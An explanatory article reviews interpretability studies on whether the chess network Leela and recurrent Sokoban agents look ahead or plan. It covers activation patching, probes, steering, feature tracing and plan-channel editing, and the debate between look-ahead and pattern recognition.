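The cut did less damage in the remaining puzzles, which are the great majority. Other heads may carry the same information there, or Leela's choice of move may not depend on it. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, an interview with Filan, Jenner said the effects in the various experiments tend to be large where they occur, but some puzzles show none. The team looked at some of these puzzles by hand and could explain why each one showed no effect, though Jenner conceded that this might not convince readers.

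A network that considers a later move should also compute what that move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues inspected Leela's weights on random boards and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, each with weights that resemble the legal moves of that piece. In a knight head, for example, each square reads mainly from squares a knight's move away. They suspected that Leela uses these heads partly to compute the consequences of future moves. A rook head could pass information to other squares about the effects of a rook on h4 before any rook is there.

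To test this, they took the heads for the piece that makes the 3rd move and zeroed the weights that let other squares read from that move's target square. In the example, this stops other squares from reading h4 in all the rook heads. They kept one connection, between h4 and the rook's starting square d4, so that Leela could still represent the move itself but not what follows from it. The experiment used puzzles whose principal variation continues beyond the 3rd move, so the example only illustrates the procedure.

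The log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. The ablation had little effect when the researchers applied it to a random square or to the heads for other types of piece, so general damage to Leela's attention can't explain the result.

The effect is more widespread than that of L12H12, but the intervention is also much larger, since cutting h4 off in 29 rook heads removes about 1,800 weights instead of one. Jenner and colleagues point out that these heads probably also serve simpler purposes, such as tracking which squares the rooks currently attack. Some of the damage may come from losing that kind of information.

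### Predicting the 3rd move with a probe

To test whether the hidden states identify the 3rd move, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe modelled on L12H12. An attention head compares the hidden states of two squares to decide how much one should read from the other. The probe makes the same kind of comparison to predict where the 3rd move will end:

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y [ (U h_y) · (V h_{t₁}) + c ]

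Here t₁ is the target square of the first move, which the researchers can take from Leela's output, and t₃ is the target square of the third. The hidden state of square y is h_y. The learned matrices U and V each reduce a hidden state from 768 numbers to 32, and c is a learned constant. The softmax function turns the 64 squares' scores into probabilities. The probe is called *bilinear* because the score is linear in each of the two hidden states, apart from the constant.

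In the example, the probe combines the hidden state of g6 with that of each square, and it is right if h4 scores highest. A separate probe of the same form predicts which square the piece comes from, given the square where it lands.

The researchers trained a probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy for the target square mostly rose through the network and peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights.

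The selection of puzzles makes a high score easier to reach. Each puzzle has only one winning 3rd move, Leela gives that move a probability of at least 50% once the position is reached, and even a very weak network can guess the opponent's 2nd move. A strong player who saw the board and the 1st move could predict the 3rd nearly every time. So the 92% does not mean that Leela has already chosen its 3rd move in 92% of ordinary positions.

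The random network is also a weak baseline, because the 77-point gap includes everything Leela gains from training. A trained network may represent which squares a rook can reach safely, or which pawns can't move without exposing the king. The probe might infer the rook's move from such facts even if Leela never did. The paper does not include a better comparison, such as a network that represents threats well but rarely finds the right move. Jenner told Filan that the random network shows only that the probe isn't "doing all the work", and that he would hesitate to make any claim about how Leela works based on the probe alone.

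The probe is most accurate at the end of layer 12. By then, L12H12 could have copied information from h4 to g6, and the probe reads both squares, so its accuracy may depend partly on the copy. That would be consistent with Leela using the information, but patching h4 does the most damage at a different layer.

The team also tried to connect the probe directly to Leela's behaviour. Subtracting the direction the probe had learned often made Leela play worse, but so did random changes to the activations. The researchers also had no result in which adding a vector from the probe made Leela choose a different move. Jenner said in the interview that the probe and the interventions have opposite weaknesses. The probe is plainly about future moves but shows only a correlation, whereas the interventions show what Leela depends on but have to be interpreted before they can be linked to future moves.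 The case for look-ahead rests on the agreement between them, since both pick out the square where the 3rd move will end. The probe could succeed by reading information that Leela doesn't use, but that wouldn't explain why patching that square harms Leela's play.

### Positions without a sacrifice

In the example, the knight lands on g6 and the pawn captures it there, so the first two moves share a target square. Jenner and colleagues report that this happens in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection. Most of these puzzles probably involve sacrifices, in which the player lets the opponent take a piece. The filter selects more of them because Little Demon 2 seems to find sacrifices particularly hard to spot.

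The effects were generally much weaker in the remaining 17% of puzzles, roughly 3,800. Most of the experiments still produced the same pattern, with the 3rd move's target square standing out, but the result for head L12H12 did not hold. Setting the one weight between the 3rd and 1st moves' target squares to zero did less damage than setting the other 4,095 to zero, the reverse of the result for all puzzles. Patching the whole head also had much less effect. The researchers checked whether the head was sending the information to the 2nd move's target square instead, but cutting that connection had even less effect.

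They suggest that L12H12 may do something different in these positions, and that parts of Leela may specialise in sacrifices. If so, the clearest part of the mechanism applies to only one family of tactics. In other positions, Leela could still look ahead through other heads, or through many heads that each contribute a little. Cruz later found that no single head stands out when all three moves end on different squares.

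### Look-ahead without a comparison of moves

Jenner and colleagues claim that Leela has learned look-ahead, but they don't claim that it has learned search. Their published experiments follow only the best line of play and don't test whether Leela compares it with other lines.

A network could look ahead without searching. Jenner describes one that examines a single promising line and, if the line turns out badly, picks a safe move by rule of thumb. In the example, such a network would follow the line from the knight's move to g6 as far as the mate on h4, then play the knight move. If a piece on h6 blocked the mate, it would play a safe move without working out what follows.

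The direction of the reasoning is also unknown. Leela might first compute that mate on h4 would be possible if the pawn were out of the way, and then find a move that draws the pawn away. Or it might start from the knight's move and compute what follows. The experiments would give the same results either way, as Jenner acknowledged to Filan.

The selection of puzzles makes search especially hard to detect. Because each puzzle has one winning move and a predictable reply, researchers have no second good line to look for. Jenner told Filan about an unpublished test on a few positions in which either of two initial moves led to checkmate. Leela's estimate of its winning chances stayed high when the team intervened on one of the moves, but fell by more than the two separate effects combined when they intervened on both. This would be expected if Leela evaluates a position by the best line available,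 which would require it to represent more than one. But the team had set up these positions by hand and found no easy way to collect many more, so the test never became a full experiment. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, and Cruz later looked for such comparisons in about 600 puzzles with two good first moves.

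## Does Leela calculate ahead or recognise patterns that span several moves?

Leela's first move often depends on information about the square its second move will land on, which Jenner and colleagues interpret as look-ahead. In 2024, a pseudonymous LessWrong author, p.b., suggested instead that Leela may have learned whole combinations from its training games, and when they work, without working out what follows from a move. Later studies have found more structure inside Leela, some of which fits one explanation and some the other.

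### The objection from multi-move patterns

In the example from Jenner and colleagues, a knight goes to g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives mate on h4. On p.b.'s account, a network might first learn that the knight move is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to move to the h-file. At this stage it would sometimes play the sacrifice when it doesn't work. With more games it would learn the exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can retreat to h6 or a black knight on g2 guards h4.

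A network that recognises patterns needs information about h4 just as much as one that calculates. Removing the information stored there would leave the network unable to detect whether the rook can use the square, and it would give the knight move a lower probability. A probe could also pick out h4, since the pattern requires a rook to go there. The patching, attention and probing results would therefore look the same for both networks. In p.b.'s view, these methods can't separate the two explanations even in principle. Leela solves the puzzles, so the information needed to solve them must be somewhere in the network, and the dispute is about how it got there.

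Look-ahead, in p.b.'s sense, is a general procedure in which the network predicts a move, works out the resulting position, predicts the reply and assesses the position at the end of the line. This procedure could discover that a bishop can block the mate on h6 even if no piece had blocked this mate in the training games. A network that recognises patterns might have a general circuit for finding the squares a bishop can reach, but without such an example it would not have learned that the circuit matters for this sacrifice. People can both calculate and recognise patterns, according to p.b., who would play the knight move instantly in a fast game after checking a few conditions. Calculation takes effort, but it finds combinations that a player has never seen.

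Jenner replied that the two explanations lie on a spectrum. A network could learn the sacrifice for those exact squares, or apply the same mechanism to the mirror image, with the king on a8. It could also learn that the pawn on h7 is effectively pinned and so does not really protect g6, which would help with captures on g6 by other pieces. Further generalisations lead gradually from simple patterns to general algorithms. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle, because some of its mechanisms, especially the attention heads, seem to work in a broad range of positions.

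This didn't persuade p.b., who still considers even a very broad pattern a pattern. The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. If Leela represents the rook's move to h4 and uses it to choose the knight move, it is looking ahead in Jenner and colleagues' sense, even if it memorised the whole sequence. The objection is stronger against the claim that Leela works out the sequence by a general method. It also weakens the patching evidence that Leela looks ahead at all, since the activations at h4 may encode only a fact about the current board.

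### A test on composed puzzles

In September 2024, p.b. published a test that uses Leela's estimate of its winning chances. p.b. reasoned that if Leela plays the first move of a mating combination because it has found the mate, its estimate should be high, but if it plays the move because the move looks right, the estimate may stay low.

The test used composed chess problems rather than positions from games. Such problems are somewhat unlike Leela's training data, and composers usually design them to be hard to guess. p.b. started with 193,704 problems from the website of a German association for chess composition, removed those with invented rules, and checked the rest with the chess engine Stockfish, which left 54,424. In many of these, White is so far ahead that several moves win, and the challenge is to find the fastest mate, which Leela was not trained to do. p.b. therefore kept only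 the 1,895 problems with exactly one winning move. In 1,274 of these, the winning side could force mate in fewer than ten of its own moves.

Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems. It solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, although people and search programs find longer mates harder. A possible reason, p.b. suggested, is that a composer with only a few moves to work with has to make the first one more surprising. Leela's average estimate of its winning chances was about 40% in the mates it solved, regardless of their length, and about 30% in those it missed. The estimate also followed the balance of pieces, falling to almost zero when White was far enough behind in material, even in problems where Leela had chosen the winning move.

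These results look more like Leela recognising promising positions than finding a forced win. p.b. accepted that they would also fit a mixture of mostly pattern recognition and occasional help from look-ahead, but nevertheless concluded that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of Leela's skill at solving puzzles or predicting game results.

Jenner replied that the problems were too hard. In many of them, Leela probably hadn't solved the position and got the first move right partly by luck, because the move was natural for other reasons. Jenner's team had excluded such cases with its weaker-network filter, so Leela's success on the remaining puzzles was better evidence that it had found the combination. But p.b. pointed out that a critic who discards every puzzle a weak network can solve could be accused of picking puzzles that are bad for networks in general.

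Sandmann and colleagues later made measurements that bear on this disagreement, although they did not set out to test it. They filtered Lichess puzzles in much the same way as Jenner and colleagues. Leela's average estimate of its winning chances was 63.0% in 23,601 puzzles it solved and 21.6% in 8,648 puzzles where a middle layer favoured the right move but the final output did not. That gap of about 41 percentage points is much larger than p.b.'s gap of 10, as one would expect if luck played a smaller role in the filtered puzzles. But the filtering may also have widened the gap, because Jenner and colleagues' criteria keep a solved puzzle only if Leela gives the right move a probability of at least 50%, and confidence in a winning move should raise the win estimate.

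Sandmann and colleagues also examined how the two outputs fit together. A consistent player's winning chances in a position s should equal the average of the chances after each move m, weighted by how likely the player is to choose it:

V(s) = Σ_m π(m | s) · V(s, m)

Here π(m | s) is the probability of the move and V(s, m) is the chance of winning after it. Leela's training doesn't enforce this equality, but the two sides were close. For the 8,648 puzzles that Leela missed, the direct estimate was 21.6% and the weighted average was 23.0%. For the puzzles it solved, they were 63.0% and 70.4%.

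The formula suggests another explanation for p.b.'s result. Suppose the right move leads to a 90% chance of winning and every other move loses. An estimate of 40% would then mean that Leela gave the right move a probability of about 44%, which could easily make it the first choice. The estimate would be low because Leela gave the rest of the probability to losing moves, even if it rated the right move as winning. This does not fully answer p.b., because a player who had calculated a forced mate would have no reason to doubt which move to play.

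Jenner and p.b. ended the exchange closer than their first statements suggest. Jenner thought it quite plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead, and he expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. But he objected to the claim that p.b.'s test had ruled out a larger role for look-ahead. After noting how carefully Jenner and colleagues spoke of look-ahead rather than search, p.b. said the two didn't disagree too much. They still disagreed over whether a clear boundary separates recognising patterns from reasoning.

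### Longer lines and alternative moves

If Leela has a general mechanism for looking ahead, it should use the same parts of the network for moves at different distances. Cruz tested this by extending the original experiments to the 5th and 7th moves, the player's third and fourth turns.

Leela treats different kinds of move sequence differently, so Cruz labels each puzzle by the squares where its moves end. In a 112 puzzle, such as the knight sacrifice, the first two moves end on the same square and the third ends elsewhere. In a 123 puzzle, all three end on different squares. In a 122 puzzle, the second and third moves end on the same square, because the player captures the piece that the opponent has just moved.

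Patching the 3rd move's target square had the largest effect in puzzles of type 112, a smaller effect in type 123 and the smallest in type 122. Cruz found the same order for the 5th move. Its target square mattered a lot in type 11223, where moves 3 to 5 repeat the pattern of a sacrifice, less in type 11234 and barely at all in type 11233. The attention head L12H12, which carries information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's square, also carried information back from the 5th move's square in some of these puzzles. The order held only roughly for the 7th move.

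This reuse is the best evidence so far for Jenner's side of the argument. If a network had stored each combination separately, there would be no obvious reason for it to handle moves 3 to 5 with the same head and in the same way as moves 1 to 3. But L12H12 matters most when the line ends in checkmate, and another head, L12H17, matters more when it doesn't. Two types of five-move puzzle also did not follow the rule that Cruz proposed for L12H12. Separate mechanisms for mates and for sacrifices fit p.b.'s view better than they fit the idea of one procedure that applies to any position. Cruz describes the head as a general pattern-matching mechanism that works at different times, which could fit either account.

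The evidence is also weaker for moves further ahead. A probe for the seventh move's target square was only slightly more accurate on Leela than on a network with random weights, and patching that square had a small effect. Cruz concludes that Leela considers up to the seventh move, and that this is near its limit. The patching result somewhat supports this, but the probe result adds little because a random network is a weak baseline.

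Cruz then looked for signs that Leela considers more than one line. The experiment needed positions with two good first moves, each followed by a predictable reply and follow-up move. Leela had to give both first moves a probability of at least 30%, and the important squares of the two lines had to differ. Only 609 puzzles out of about four million met these and a few other conditions.

In these puzzles, patching the square where one line's first move ends made the other first move more likely, and patching the square of one line's 3rd move often had the same effect. This is roughly what we would expect if Leela relies on a later move to judge one line, since damaging that information should make it switch to the other. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single best line. The switch alone is not very informative, because the probabilities of all moves must add up to one, so anything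 that weakens one strong candidate helps the other. However, a later square influences the odds between the two first moves, which suggests that Leela represents part of both lines at once.

A network with two stored patterns would behave the same way. Each pattern would add to the score of its own first move, and removing a condition for one pattern would shift the network's preference towards the other pattern's move. Cruz acknowledges that the study cannot show whether Leela's behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

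### Solutions that the last layers discard

To study what happens when Leela gets a puzzle wrong, Sandmann and colleagues used the *logit lens*, which shows the move Leela would play if it stopped computing at a given middle layer. The method takes the hidden states from that layer, skips the updates from later layers and passes the result to the network's output stage.

Leela's moves improve from layer to layer, but most of the improvement comes in the later layers. In a tournament between versions of Leela that stop at different layers, the version that stops after layer 5 was rated 993, the one that stops after layer 10 only 1082, and the full network 2268. But in many puzzles, a middle layer ranked the right move first and the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles* and collected 8,648 of them. They kept a puzzle only if Leela, given the first move,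 would find the rest of the winning line. In 87.3% of them, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela chose a quiet move instead.

To test whether look-ahead had failed in the forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the original experiments. Patching the 3rd move's target square again had a large effect on the probability Leela still gave the right move. A bilinear probe like the original one predicted the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The probe needs the first move's target square as input, and because Leela chooses the wrong first move in the forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues supplied the correct move's square.

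In the knight example, this would be like giving the probe the knight's move to g6 and having it predict where the player will move next. The 79% therefore shows that a probe can predict the continuation when given the key move, but not that Leela had selected the key move at any point or that the probe could have found the whole combination.

A further experiment gives better evidence that the middle layers use the information. Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching the 3rd move's square had a clear effect and the right move was still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. They then cut the connection in L12H12 from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's square. The right move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, and in 44.4% when they also cut the matching connection in another head, L13H3. When they instead cut only the strongest other connection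 in L12H12, the right move lost first place in 5.8%. Leela's temporary solution therefore depended on information from the later square in a substantial minority of these puzzles.

Sandmann and colleagues think that a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution. They measured how strongly each layer's preferred moves favour things such as the safety of the player's own king, and found that the late layers increasingly favour safer moves. They then steered the hidden states at layer 13, just before the final layer, so that Leela gave less weight to avoiding the opponent's threats. With this steering, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share it solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, a far larger gain than steering with random vectors produced.

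The steering result shows that a preference for safety contributes to these mistakes. It is weaker evidence that the middle layers had already calculated the answer. Most of the right moves are sacrifices or other forcing moves, which a push towards aggressive play would favour even without calculation. The same steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set for which the logit lens had found no solution at any layer.

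Leela's win estimates also complicate the claim that it solves a forgotten puzzle internally. Its estimate of winning averaged 21.6% on the original board, but 75.6% when the researchers played the right move and ran Leela on the new board. So Leela usually rates the position after the sacrifice as good, but in these puzzles a single run on the position before it does not reliably take that into account. About 23% of the forgotten puzzles are mates in two, where the player mates on their second turn. Reliable look-ahead over even one step should find the right move there. Sandmann and colleagues attribute the failure to the late layers, which may also explain the low estimate, since the choice of move and the win estimate both depend on those layers.

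None of this answers p.b.'s objection. Sandmann and colleagues identify look-ahead with the same kinds of experiment that p.b. says would also give positive results if Leela were recognising multi-move patterns. Their findings would fit equally well if a middle layer recognised a familiar sacrifice and a later layer rejected it because giving up a piece is usually bad.

### Tracing the features behind a move

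In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the information that patching can only locate. They studied BT4, a Leela network with as many layers as the one in the earlier studies but larger hidden states. For each part of the network, they trained a replacement that imitates its output by combining features, with 30 of 16,384 active on each square. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as "the opponent has a knight here" or "an opposing rook covers this square". They then removed features one at a time to see which affected a move's probability and which affected each other. The replacements are approximate, so this tracing can miss part of the computation.

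One of their examples is a mate in two with the same knight sacrifice on g6. Features for the pawn's control of g6 were active, as were a group of features for a rook attack on h4. A feature in one of the last attention layers passed information from h4 to g6. This makes the original finding more specific, because the information on h4 concerns an attack by a rook that has not yet moved there. A pattern that spans several moves would also include this information. To show that Leela had worked out the mate, the researchers would need to find features for the position after the pawn's capture, or for the steps that lead to it.

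Lin and colleagues' main case study gives less support to the idea that Leela calculates. White can give mate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. When the researchers removed White's own pawn from g2, which has no role in the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. Deleting only the feature that registers this pawn had nearly the same effect. They suggest that BT4 overrates its defensive position when the pawn is there and so favours a cautious move. A procedure that played out the queen's capture would find the mate with or without the pawn. This is a single, unusual position, and BT4 solves 99.6% of one-move mates, but the mistake is easier to explain if BT4 chooses moves by weighing many learned cues against one another.

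Lin and colleagues also report that Leela reasons about candidate moves in parallel. They compared the 100 most influential features for each of its top two moves. On average, 7.05% of the distinct features in the two sets appeared in both. This overlap was 1.63% when Leela strongly favoured one move, and would have been 0.17% for randomly chosen features. Removing a feature also affected other features for the same move much more than those for the rival move.

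"Parallel" here means that BT4 computes the scores of different moves mostly with different features, not that it follows several lines of play at the same time. Two separate pattern detectors would also share few features, and Leela scores each move from only two squares, which encourages the separation. Cruz's experiment on alternative lines is more relevant to search, since it changes information about later moves.

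In tests on Lichess puzzles, BT4's accuracy fell steadily as the mates became longer:

| Mate in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.6% | 97.0% | 89.0% | 77.6% | 70.7% |

This is the decline that p.b. expected from look-ahead but did not find in composed problems. The choice of puzzles may explain the difference, since composers choose the first move to surprise the solver, while Lichess puzzles come from actual games. Pattern recognition would also produce a decline, because a particular five-move mate appears in far fewer training games than a particular two-move mate. Difficulty at greater depth is therefore poor evidence for either look-ahead or pattern recognition.

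### Where the two explanations make different predictions

The two explanations make the most clearly different predictions about combinations whose parts are familiar but never occur together in training. For example, a sacrifice might usually lead to mate, but in the test position a bishop can block the mate in a way that no training game contains. A network that uses a general procedure for calculating ahead should find the block, while one that relies on a multi-move pattern should miss it and play the sacrifice anyway. The test needs a new relation between pieces, not just a new position, because nearly every game of chess soon reaches a position that no one has played before, and a network that recognises patterns can handle that.

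Jenner and colleagues' altered boards come close to such a test. But the researchers kept only the alterations that steered Leela away from the original move, so the boards show that Leela responds to some obstacles but can't measure how often it fails to respond. They also didn't check whether similar obstacles had appeared in Leela's training games. An experiment could reuse their method, keep every alteration that spoils the combination, and compare Leela's responses to common and rare kinds of defence.

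In the discussion with Jenner, p.b. proposed a more controlled version. A network would learn both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate. The researchers would remove one type of mate from the mate-prediction examples but keep it in the move-choice examples. The network would then learn to play the combination without being trained to predict that it leads to mate. A network that looks ahead can still recognise the mate by following its own moves to the end, but p.b. expects one that relies on patterns to fail nearly every time.

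Jenner expected the network to succeed if the missing type of mate was narrow, but was less sure about a broad type such as all back-rank mates, in which a rook or queen traps the king on the edge of the board. He added that success would be more likely if the two tasks shared most of the network. A feature learned for choosing the move could then help predict the mate even without calculation. Failure on a narrow type of mate would therefore be strong evidence for p.b.'s view, but success would be harder to interpret. Jenner and p.b. left this as a thought experiment.

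Another test is to use slightly modified rules or positions absent from the training data, both of which Cruz suggests for future work. If a knight moved differently, a network that calculates would fail too, because its weights contain the old knight moves. It is fairer to keep the pieces' moves and change the aim or the arrangement. p.b. suggested training Leela further on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to checkmate one king. A procedure for following moves would still be valuable there, while stored knowledge about how to beat an opponent would be of little use. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than an untrained network would, but mostly thanks to something closer to pattern recognition than to search. The two would therefore not have disagreed much about the outcome, and faster learning alone would not have shown which of them was right.

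*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) did test transfer, but on a different chess transformer, trained only to imitate moves. The network reliably made legal moves in positions very unlike those in its training data. It only partly adapted its strategy to Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces on the back row, and to Horde, in which one side has a mass of pawns. Programs that search explicitly played both variants better. Against people on Lichess, however, the network played Chess960 nearly as well as standard chess.

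Jenner's spectrum would lead us to expect partial transfer of this kind, but it is weak evidence about look-ahead in particular. A network can follow the rules in a strange position without considering what happens next, and it can lose strength in a variant because it misjudges positions, even if it follows the moves correctly. Among these studies, p.b.'s composed problems come closest to testing transfer in Leela itself, but we can't tell from them how many of the first moves were lucky. According to p.b., to show that Leela doesn't reason in this way, researchers would have to control the training data across several training runs or have much more powerful tools for reading networks.

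## Can a plan be read and changed inside agents that play Sokoban?

In small networks that play Sokoban, researchers can read a planned route from the hidden states, watch it change before the first move, and edit it so that the agent takes a different route. They have also traced much of the process that builds the route by studying the network's weights. These results bear on the question p.b. raised about Leela, whether a network works out what to do by a general procedure or has learned patterns that span several moves.

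### The game and the agent

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there for good (*PACE*, 2026). Other mistakes are harder to see. Suppose a corridor has one target at its entrance, and a second box and target at its far end. Pushing a nearby box onto the entrance target looks like progress, but it blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete (*SokoBench*, 2026), which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a limited amount of memory.

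*An investigation of model-free planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, called DRC. It learns by reinforcement learning, playing many levels while training adjusts its weights to earn more reward. The agent gets a large reward for finishing a level, a small reward for each box on a target, and a small penalty for each step. Its designers gave it no planning algorithm and no simulator of the game.

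The most studied version has three layers, each with a hidden state of 32 numbers for every square. Each layer updates a square's numbers using information mainly from that square and its neighbours. The network runs all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. It also keeps its hidden states from one move to the next, so unlike Leela, it can store a plan and use it several moves later.

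### Reading the plan from each square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, guessed that the agent would represent its plan square by square on the map. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether and in which direction the agent will step onto it again before the level ends, and whether and in which direction a box will leave it. Each prediction is one of the four directions or "never". The simplest probe uses only the 32 numbers for that square in one layer.

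For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the contents of the board. Because "never" is the right answer for most squares, they calculated an F1 score for each answer and averaged the five. These are the scores for the best layer:

| Prediction | Hidden state, one square | Board, one square | Hidden state, 3 × 3 squares | Board, 3 × 3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's steps | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
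| Box pushes | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

Adding the neighbouring squares as input helps the board probes a lot and the hidden-state probes very little, so the hidden state stores most of its information about a square at that square. But the board probes are a weak baseline, because a linear probe given nine squares can't take account of a wall further away, while the hidden state can contain information from the whole board. The gap between the two kinds of probe shows that the network has combined information from distant squares, but not that it uses the result.

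Bush and colleagues also tried to predict which move the agent would make one to ten steps later. Even probes that read an entire layer did only slightly better than probes that read the board. The agent seems to store where things will go rather than a timed list of moves.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC agent. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The two teams share an author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, but they worked at the same time and trained separate agents.

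### How the plan changes before the agent moves

Bush and colleagues applied a probe after every tick to follow a plan as it formed. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. In one level, the first decoded route took a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box. Over the next ticks, a longer route that worked replaced this one. In other levels, the routes for two boxes led to the same target until one of them switched to another target.

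The plans also responded to changes in the level. When the researchers placed a wall across a planned route, a new route appeared in the plan, but when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan only sometimes changed.

Bush and colleagues built these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, so the examples can't show how often such revisions happen. For a broader measure, they made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The decoded plan matched the agent's later behaviour more closely over those ticks.

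This shows more than a single successful probe could, because the early plans contain the kinds of error we would expect in an unfinished route. It doesn't establish that the agent compares alternatives, because a network that gradually improved a single guess would also become easier to predict.

### Editing the plan

Bush and colleagues tried to change the agent's plan by adding the probe's vectors, such as the one for "a box will go right from here", at chosen squares. They designed 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chooses the short option. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and a vector for the direction needed at the start of the long one. They counted the edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level the long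 way. As a baseline, they used random vectors of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box route, probe vectors | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, though their results varied widely. Some may simply have disturbed the short route enough that the agent avoided it. The edits were also heavy-handed, since the researchers reapplied the "never" vectors at every step. Without those vectors, the edits worked less well, especially for the agent's own path.

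Another experiment gives better evidence of look-ahead. It used 200 levels with a corridor like the one described above. The agent normally solved none of them, but it solved the vast majority when it had to stand still for a few steps first. The researchers then tried to replace the extra time with an edit that added, at the entrance square, the vector for the agent stepping into the corridor. This edit was highly successful in the second layer.

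The added vector represents a later step by the agent, and it changed what the agent did with the box before that step. The agent may need only a simple learned rule, such as keeping boxes off squares it still has to cross, but following that rule also means using a later step to choose the current one.

Taufeeque and colleagues considered such handmade levels too easy and tested edits on standard hard ones. They changed the direction that the probe decoded for a box and checked whether the agent pushed it that way. The agent did so in 49.3% of cases. In 82.5%, at least one of the three other directions worked. Some edits seem to have failed because the new push would have left the box stuck. When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually went back to a better plan, which suggests that it keeps recomputing its route from the board.

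Edits to the agent's own planned steps worked in only 7.1% of cases, even though the probe for those steps was fairly accurate, so the agent seems to plan mainly in terms of box movements.

### What the agent does with extra time

DRC agents do better when they see the same board several times, which led Guez and colleagues to claim that they plan. A network that only matched the board to a learned response would gain little from the repetition. Making Taufeeque and colleagues' agent stand still for six steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. In the levels that it solved only with this extra time, the agent placed its first box about four steps too early when it didn't have the time.

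Bush and colleagues found that the agent needed more time on levels with longer corridors. It solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three extra steps when it was 14 squares long. We would expect this if the agent builds a route backward from the far end, a few squares at a time, and the route has to reach the entrance before the agent acts.

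The agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that this gives it time to compute. When they forced it to stand still for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. The decoded plan was also worse when a circle began than at comparable moments (an F1 score of 51% versus 68%), and it then improved faster than usual. A poor plan has more room for improvement, so the faster rate is weak evidence. Stronger evidence is that agents trained with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty did so in place of many of the circles.

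### How the weights build a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that they could read the plan without a probe. Each layer has 32 *channels*, and each channel stores one number for every square on the board. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 hold parts of the plan. In a "box right" channel, for example, a strong value at a square means that a box there will go right.

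Suppose a box is four squares to the left of a target, with open floor between them. One set of weights detects the box and the target, and activates "box right" at the box's square and at the last square before the target. Another set copies these values to neighbouring squares, forward from the box and backward from the target. After one copy in each direction, all four squares that the box has to leave are active, and the route is complete. Separate weights add turns, but they are weaker, so the network tends to continue in a straight line.

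Obstacles produce negative values. When a growing route hits a wall, the copying weights carry the negative value back along the route and weaken it, so an alternative can replace it. When two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. A few other channels extract the direction at the agent's own square, which becomes the next move.

To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 plan channels had stored from earlier steps, but let the network recompute them from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 41.3% when they erased a random 37 of the 59, and by 10.5% when they erased the 37 channels outside the plan. The agent therefore relies on the stored plan in ordinary play.

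They could also redirect the agent by editing the channels. Edits to box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits made with the earlier probes. For the agent's own steps, channel edits worked 53.2% of the time and probe edits 20.7%. The researchers conclude that the probes had relied partly on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

The account also helped the researchers fix the agent's failure on larger grids. The agent trained on 10 × 10 grids and, with a modified output stage, could solve simple zigzag levels up to 15 × 15. On larger grids, the values in the plan faded before a route was complete. Making the weights that update the hidden state 20% stronger let the agent solve zigzags up to 25 × 25.

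The explanation is partial. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the channels. They don't know how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent one square sometimes changes its plan. They found the same main components in four other DRC agents trained from different starting weights, so the mechanism is not specific to one training run.

### Whether this is search

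In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search. They found no sign that it holds several plans at once and scores them, and the time it needed for a level was unrelated to how many positions a standard search program examines on that level. In a later study, they found two competing routes active at the same time, with one suppressing the other. If search means comparing possible continuations, the agent does a simple form of it.

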